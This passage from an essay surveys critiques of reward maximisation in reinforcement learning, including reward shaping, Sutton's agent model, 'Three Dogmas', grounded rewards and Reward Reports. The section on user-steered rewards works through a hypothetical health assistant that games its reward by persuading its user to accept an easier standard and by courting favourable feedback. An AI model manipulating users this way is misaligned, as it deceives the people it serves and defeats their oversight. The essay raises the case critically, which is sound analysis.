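Language model developers gave up the learned critic but kept the goal of maximising expected reward. Many proposals in earlier sections change the goal itself. If every research group chose its own goal, the field would lose several benefits of sharing one definition of value.

### What the shared definition provides

A common goal makes results comparable. Bellemare and colleagues could compare C51 with DQN on 57 Atari games because both agents maximised the same expected return. Mertens and colleagues could not rank their four algorithms for assigning workers to toxic tasks this way, because the algorithms optimised different criteria.

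Algorithms also move easily between applications. John Schulman and others first tested PPO on simulated robots and Atari games, and developers later used it to train chatbots.

Proofs carry over too. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) gives the example of reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to help an agent reach a distant goal. A runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours might reward herself whenever she beats the previous day's time. Unless she also penalizes herself for getting slower, her best policy is to slow down and speed up again forever.

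In 1999 Andrew Ng and colleagues found the general form of such rewards. The designer gives each state a "potential" $\Phi(s)$, such as the runner's current fitness, and adds to every reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Along an endless trajectory, every potential except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. If the potentials are bounded, the added rewards therefore sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$, whatever the agent does. This changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The proof does not depend on how the agent learns, so it applies to both Q-learning and PPO.

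The shaping theorem depends on adding up rewards. Suppose there is no discounting, and one route gives rewards of 1 and then 1, while another gives 5 and then 0. The first route passes through a state with a potential of 10, and all other potentials are 0. Shaping changes the first route's rewards to 11 and −9. Their sum is still 2, so the second route remains better for an agent that maximizes the sum. But the chemist who cares only about the largest single reward would now compare 11 with 5 and switch to the wrong route. She needs a different theorem, as would the users of many of the 17 formalisms that Subramani and colleagues compared.

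Rewards are also easier to combine than behaviours. In an example from Abel and Ho, a rat knows two routes: the best one for collecting a big cheese and a small blue one, and the best one for collecting the big cheese and a small pink one. If it averages the routes, it may walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones, whereas adding the rewards and planning again lets it collect all three.

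### A common model of the agent

In *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker*, Sutton (2022) proposes a model of the agent to be shared by psychology, artificial intelligence, economics, control theory and neuroscience. It includes nothing specific to any organism, world or application. The agent has inputs, outputs and a goal, and its parts handle perception, decision-making, internal evaluation and prediction of the world. In reinforcement learning, the goal is to maximise a scalar reward, and the value function provides the internal evaluation.

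The case for this list of parts is stronger than the case for representing value as a single number. Psychologists and economists can agree that an agent evaluates its prospects even if they disagree about how. Hayden and Niv, for example, doubt that the brain measures everything on one scale. A vector of values or a distribution of returns would also be a form of internal evaluation, so Sutton's model could still hold without the Bellman value function in its usual form.

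*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, by David Abel, Mark Ho and Anna Harutyunyan, also calls for a standard model of the agent. It points out that researchers have a standard model of the environment, the MDP, but no equivalent for the agent. Q-learning doesn't fill that role because it is only one procedure an agent might use. Abel and his co-authors want to give up this one-sided focus on environments and the habit of treating learning as a search that ends when the agent finds a solution. They would rather study agents that keep adapting.

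Researchers can give up these two assumptions and still keep the value function. An agent that never stops learning can still estimate its expected return under its current policy. The Bellman optimality equation becomes less important because it describes an endpoint that the agent may never reach.

The meaning of "adapting" is less clear. Hadi, in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning (David Abel)*, a summary of a March 2026 journal club meeting, calls this the thinnest part of the argument and asks what the agent should adapt to, and over what timescale. *Three Dogmas* also quotes the 2018 edition of Sutton and Barto's textbook as saying that an agent always tries to increase its reward but need not reach the maximum. A participant at the meeting said that this passage was in a 2015 draft and was left out of the published book.

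### Goals that resist comparison

The third "dogma" in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* is the reward hypothesis, which the paper would qualify rather than drop. A designer who writes down a Markov reward accepts all five axioms that Bowling and colleagues identified. The paper questions one of these axioms in particular, completeness, citing the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that some things cannot be compared unless we say in what respect.

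Suppose someone has no preference between a walk on the beach and breakfast. If the two were exactly equal in value, slightly better coffee would make breakfast the better option. But the person may still have no preference between the walk and the improved breakfast. Giving each option a single number can't represent this attitude, because the walk would have to equal both breakfasts, although one breakfast is better than the other.

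Two numbers can represent it. If the walk scores (3, 1), the breakfast (1, 3) and the improved breakfast (1, 4), the improved breakfast dominates the plain one, and neither dominates the walk. But the person still has to choose what to do on Saturday morning, and the vectors do not determine that choice.

At the journal club, Michael DeWeese defended scalar reward on practical grounds. He argued that brains have a common currency, roughly dopamine, that works for things as different as apples and walks on the beach. Apparent violations of the axioms might come from shortcuts a limited brain has to take. DeWeese and Abel agreed that it is useful to know what assumptions come with using a reward, whether or not one accepts them. Hadi also reports Abel's suggestion that learning with several "channels" of reward, like the red, green and blue of an image, might unite the different approaches.

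Abel and Ho look for a way to unify the field through what goals mean. They compare rewards to the grammar of a language and preferences between policies to its meaning. If the worker from the first section earned 10 and 20 per step instead of 1 and 2, every value would be ten times as large, but training would still be the better choice. The two reward functions mean the same thing because they rank policies in the same way. Researchers who write goals in different languages could then compare those goals by how they rank policies.

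They list 11 such languages and mark eight as more expressive than Markov reward. Calling all eight more expressive is too simple, because at least one of them, average reward per step, ignores early differences that a discounted reward can express.

Abel and Ho suspect that any goal an agent could have for its experience amounts to some kind of preference relation. Even if they are right, two groups could agree on what a goal means and still have no algorithm in common. The generalised Bellman theorems of Rosas and colleagues partly fill this gap by identifying goals that can share a recursion.

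### Rewards that users can steer

David Silver and Richard Sutton keep the scalar reward but change where it comes from. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they propose agents that learn throughout their lives from the results of their own actions. *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026), a blog post that supports this direction, summarises their argument that a system trained only to reproduce human knowledge cannot reliably discover what humans don't already know.

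Silver and Sutton want rewards to be "grounded", meaning they come from measurable events rather than from a person judging an action in advance. If a user asks a health assistant to improve their fitness, the reward might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. A neural network would compute the combination and adjust it according to the user's feedback. If the user complained that the assistant was sacrificing sleep for exercise, the network would give sleep more weight.

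This improves on guessing the right weights before training, but at any given moment the agent still maximises one number, and it may be able to influence how that number changes. Suppose the assistant earns a reward of 1 per week by the user's present standard. It could instead spend a week persuading the user to accept an easier standard, earning nothing that week and 2 per week afterwards. These are the same numbers as in the worker's choice about training. With a discount factor of 0.9 per week, persuasion is worth 18 and honest help is worth 10.

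A designer could leave the user's standard out of the assistant's state so that the assistant cannot plan to change it, but then the reward would no longer be Markov, as in the café example. Further feedback from the user might expose the manipulation, unless the assistant has also learned to get favorable feedback.

### Calls to replace Bellman value

Even critics of the Bellman notion of value seem rarely to call for abandoning it. Most critics from 2025 and 2026 would supplement it or object to a particular use of it. Harutyunyan and colleagues propose coherence as a second principle, but describe this as a refinement of "reward is enough" for worlds without a Markov state.

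Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, draw on biology to propose novelty search as a complementary model of adaptation. Novelty search favours behaviour that differs from what has been tried before, whether or not it brings the agent closer to a fixed target. It still needs a measure of how new a behaviour is, and this measure can be a single number. The main difference from the standard model is that this score depends on history, because it falls when the agent repeats a behaviour. Hamidi and Deacon also want to base the theory of agency on thermodynamic accounts of the origin of life.

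*Theoretical Barriers in Bellman-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) objects to the Bellman equation as a learning tool. It considers a learner that starts with a set of candidate value functions and discards those that violate the equation on the trajectories it has seen. Some of these functions take a goal as a second input, so that the learner can also practise on goals other than the one it was given. The paper proves that, in certain constructed problems, applying the equation to these other goals rules out no candidates, so the extra practice teaches the learner nothing. This result is a reason to look for better algorithms, but it does not show that expected return is the wrong objective.

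*Dynamic Value Spaces* (2025), a talk on robots and other embodied systems, criticises the use of a single fixed objective. It represents a value system as a probability distribution over ways of weighting several values, and updates this distribution as the agent interacts with a person. If the distribution gives equal probability to the weights (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), and the agent maximises its average weighted score, it will make the same choices as an agent with fixed weights of (0.5, 0.5). The distribution matters only if the agent also uses it to learn, to ask questions or to avoid outcomes that are bad under either set of weights.

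Fox and Loewenstein would question the objective rather than the algorithms. Textbooks still use the Bellman recursion. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, from August 2026, calls it "one of the deepest ideas in reinforcement learning".

### How researchers treat the question

Since 2024, the Reinforcement Learning Conference has hosted Finding the Frame, a workshop on the field's basic concepts. Davidson and Gureckis presented a paper there in 2024 on complex and structured goals. They argued, according to Abel and Ho, that two representations of the same goal can differ in how easily an agent learns from them or combines them with other goals.

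The 2025 workshop's list of *Accepted Papers* has 27 entries. Hanna and Corrado won the award for the most thought-provoking paper with *Thinking is Another Form of Control*. Another paper proposed that agents curate their own knowledge instead of maximising external reward, and Hamidi and Deacon presented their evolutionary critique. Judging by their titles, though, most of the papers try to improve or better understand existing methods, on topics such as how to reset simulators and reuse data.

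RLC's *Finding the Frame* (2026), the call for that year's workshop, invited work "rethinking goals, agents, models, values". The philosopher Sara Aronowitz was one of the workshop's four invited speakers. Its papers included RENEW, which Assistive Autonomy's *Reinforcement Learning Conference 2026* (2026) describes as ongoing work on learning models of the world from preferences. On the same day, RLC's *Workshop on Reinforcement Learning Beyond Rewards* (2026) discussed what agents can learn from experience without rewards.

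Philosophers have also joined in. The organisers of the May 2026 symposium at UMass Amherst asked for both new technical methods and philosophical analysis, so that reinforcement learning would better reflect "normative, cognitive, or experiential considerations" (UMass, 2026). An invitational workshop followed in August at the Mila institute in Montreal.

The main conference gives a better idea of everyday research. The contents page of its journal, RLJ (2026), lists about 150 papers, including *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*. Judging by titles, roughly one in ten deals with risk, safety constraints, several objectives, fairness or goals written in logic. Many others are about temporal-difference learning, Q-learning or critics. Reviewers evidently accept work that questions the standard definition, but few researchers have stopped using it.

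The critics are also less independent than the number of papers suggests. Will Dabney co-authored the papers on C51, the expressivity of Markov reward, the axioms behind the reward hypothesis, distributional dynamic programming, and coherence. Abel co-authored three of these five and *Three Dogmas*. Several of the people who have done most to find the limits of the Bellman value function have also extended it.

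### Metaphor, tool and framework

Some disagreements about reinforcement learning arise because people use the term for different things. Nathan Lambert and Gilbert, in *Three seasons of RL*, a blog post from around 2023, distinguish three uses:

- As a metaphor, reinforcement learning stands for general intelligence. In a 2016 talk, Silver showed a slide that read "DL + RL = AGI", which meant that deep learning and reinforcement learning together would produce artificial general intelligence.
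- As a tool, it improves a particular system, such as a walking robot or a chatbot.
- As a framework, it describes any deployed system that influences the people it learns from. A video recommender, for example, changes what its users want to watch next.

The objections to Bellman value matter more in some cases than in others. The café owner's inexpressible task is a problem for the claim that maximising reward amounts to intelligence, but an engineer whose robot walks well can ignore it. For a recommender, it matters most whether the model of the environment includes the system's own effects on people. If the model leaves them out, a value function that was exactly right for last year's users can become wrong as the recommendations change those users.

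Lambert has also criticised the belief that one reward function can contain every measure a technology company cares about. In Interconnects' *Reward is not enough*, he calls this belief "endemic" to current applications of deep learning.

### Reward Reports

Lambert, Gilbert and others developed Reward Reports to track what a deployed system optimises. Developers already publish model cards, which describe how they trained a model and how well it performs. Gilbert and Lambert argue that model cards do not capture how a system changes over time. A Reward Report states the purpose of the optimisation, and its authors update it on a regular schedule and whenever a listed trigger occurs. For ChatGPT, one trigger would be a switch to a new underlying model.

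The dam from earlier sections shows what such a document could contain:

- **Purpose:** the agent maximises income from electricity, minus penalties for undelivered irrigation water and for dangerous water levels above the town.
- **Responsibility:** the regional water authority set the penalties after consulting farmers and residents, and the residents objected to the flood penalty as too low.
- **Omissions:** the reward takes no account of fish.
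- **Updates:** the authority revises the document every autumn, and also after any flood warning, retraining of the agent or large change in demand for water.
- **History:** each entry records a change to the reward and what happened afterwards.

The last two items would catch a change in demand that the value function misses. Once the agent makes the water supply reliable, farmers may plant thirstier crops. The same releases of water then leave them short, although nobody has changed the reward. An agent trained on the old demand would keep overestimating the value of its policy until somebody noticed that demand had risen.

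There is little evidence that developers have adopted Reward Reports. Gilbert and Lambert expected confusion about the role of reinforcement learning to hold back adoption. They also noted that developers hardly ever publish learning curves with their models, which would be a much smaller step. There is also no good evidence yet that a Reward Report changes what a company does.

### Whose values count

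No equation can decide whether the farmers or the town should have priority, so a critic could correctly say that all the formalisms in the earlier sections miss the point. Neither Harsanyi's theorem nor the methods that learn groups' value systems supply the weights.

But the choice of formalism affects whose values a model can represent. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe their weighted-sum model as "welfarist utilitarian". It cannot represent the view of a resident who believes that preventing deaths has strict priority over everything else, however carefully the researchers consult her.

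The formalism also limits what documentation can achieve. Suppose the dam's agent maximises a weighted sum, and the farmers and the town would both accept a compromise that no weights can select, like the (0.4, 0.4) outcome in earlier examples. Even if a Reward Report stated the weights accurately, the two groups could not get the compromise by changing them. They would first have to learn that the problem lies in the weighted sum.

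Conversely, a company could write an accurate Reward Report for a system that gives the town no weight. Residents would learn from the report whom to complain to, but only a law, a regulator or a contract could oblige the company to respond.

*Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) treats people, software and rules as one system. The system is in equilibrium when its members' values agree with the norms that govern them. This agreement does not last, because members come and go and their values change. Ajmeri and colleagues therefore want methods to detect disagreement and restore equilibrium by refining the norms or influencing the members' values.

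Influencing people's values raises the same concern as the health assistant talking its user into an easier standard. If the town objects to the flood risk, the authority could restore agreement by releasing more water or by persuading residents to worry less. Persuasion may be legitimate if the residents have overestimated the danger, but otherwise it is manipulation. A measure of agreement alone would score both cases the same, so someone other than the system's operator needs the power to check which has occurred.
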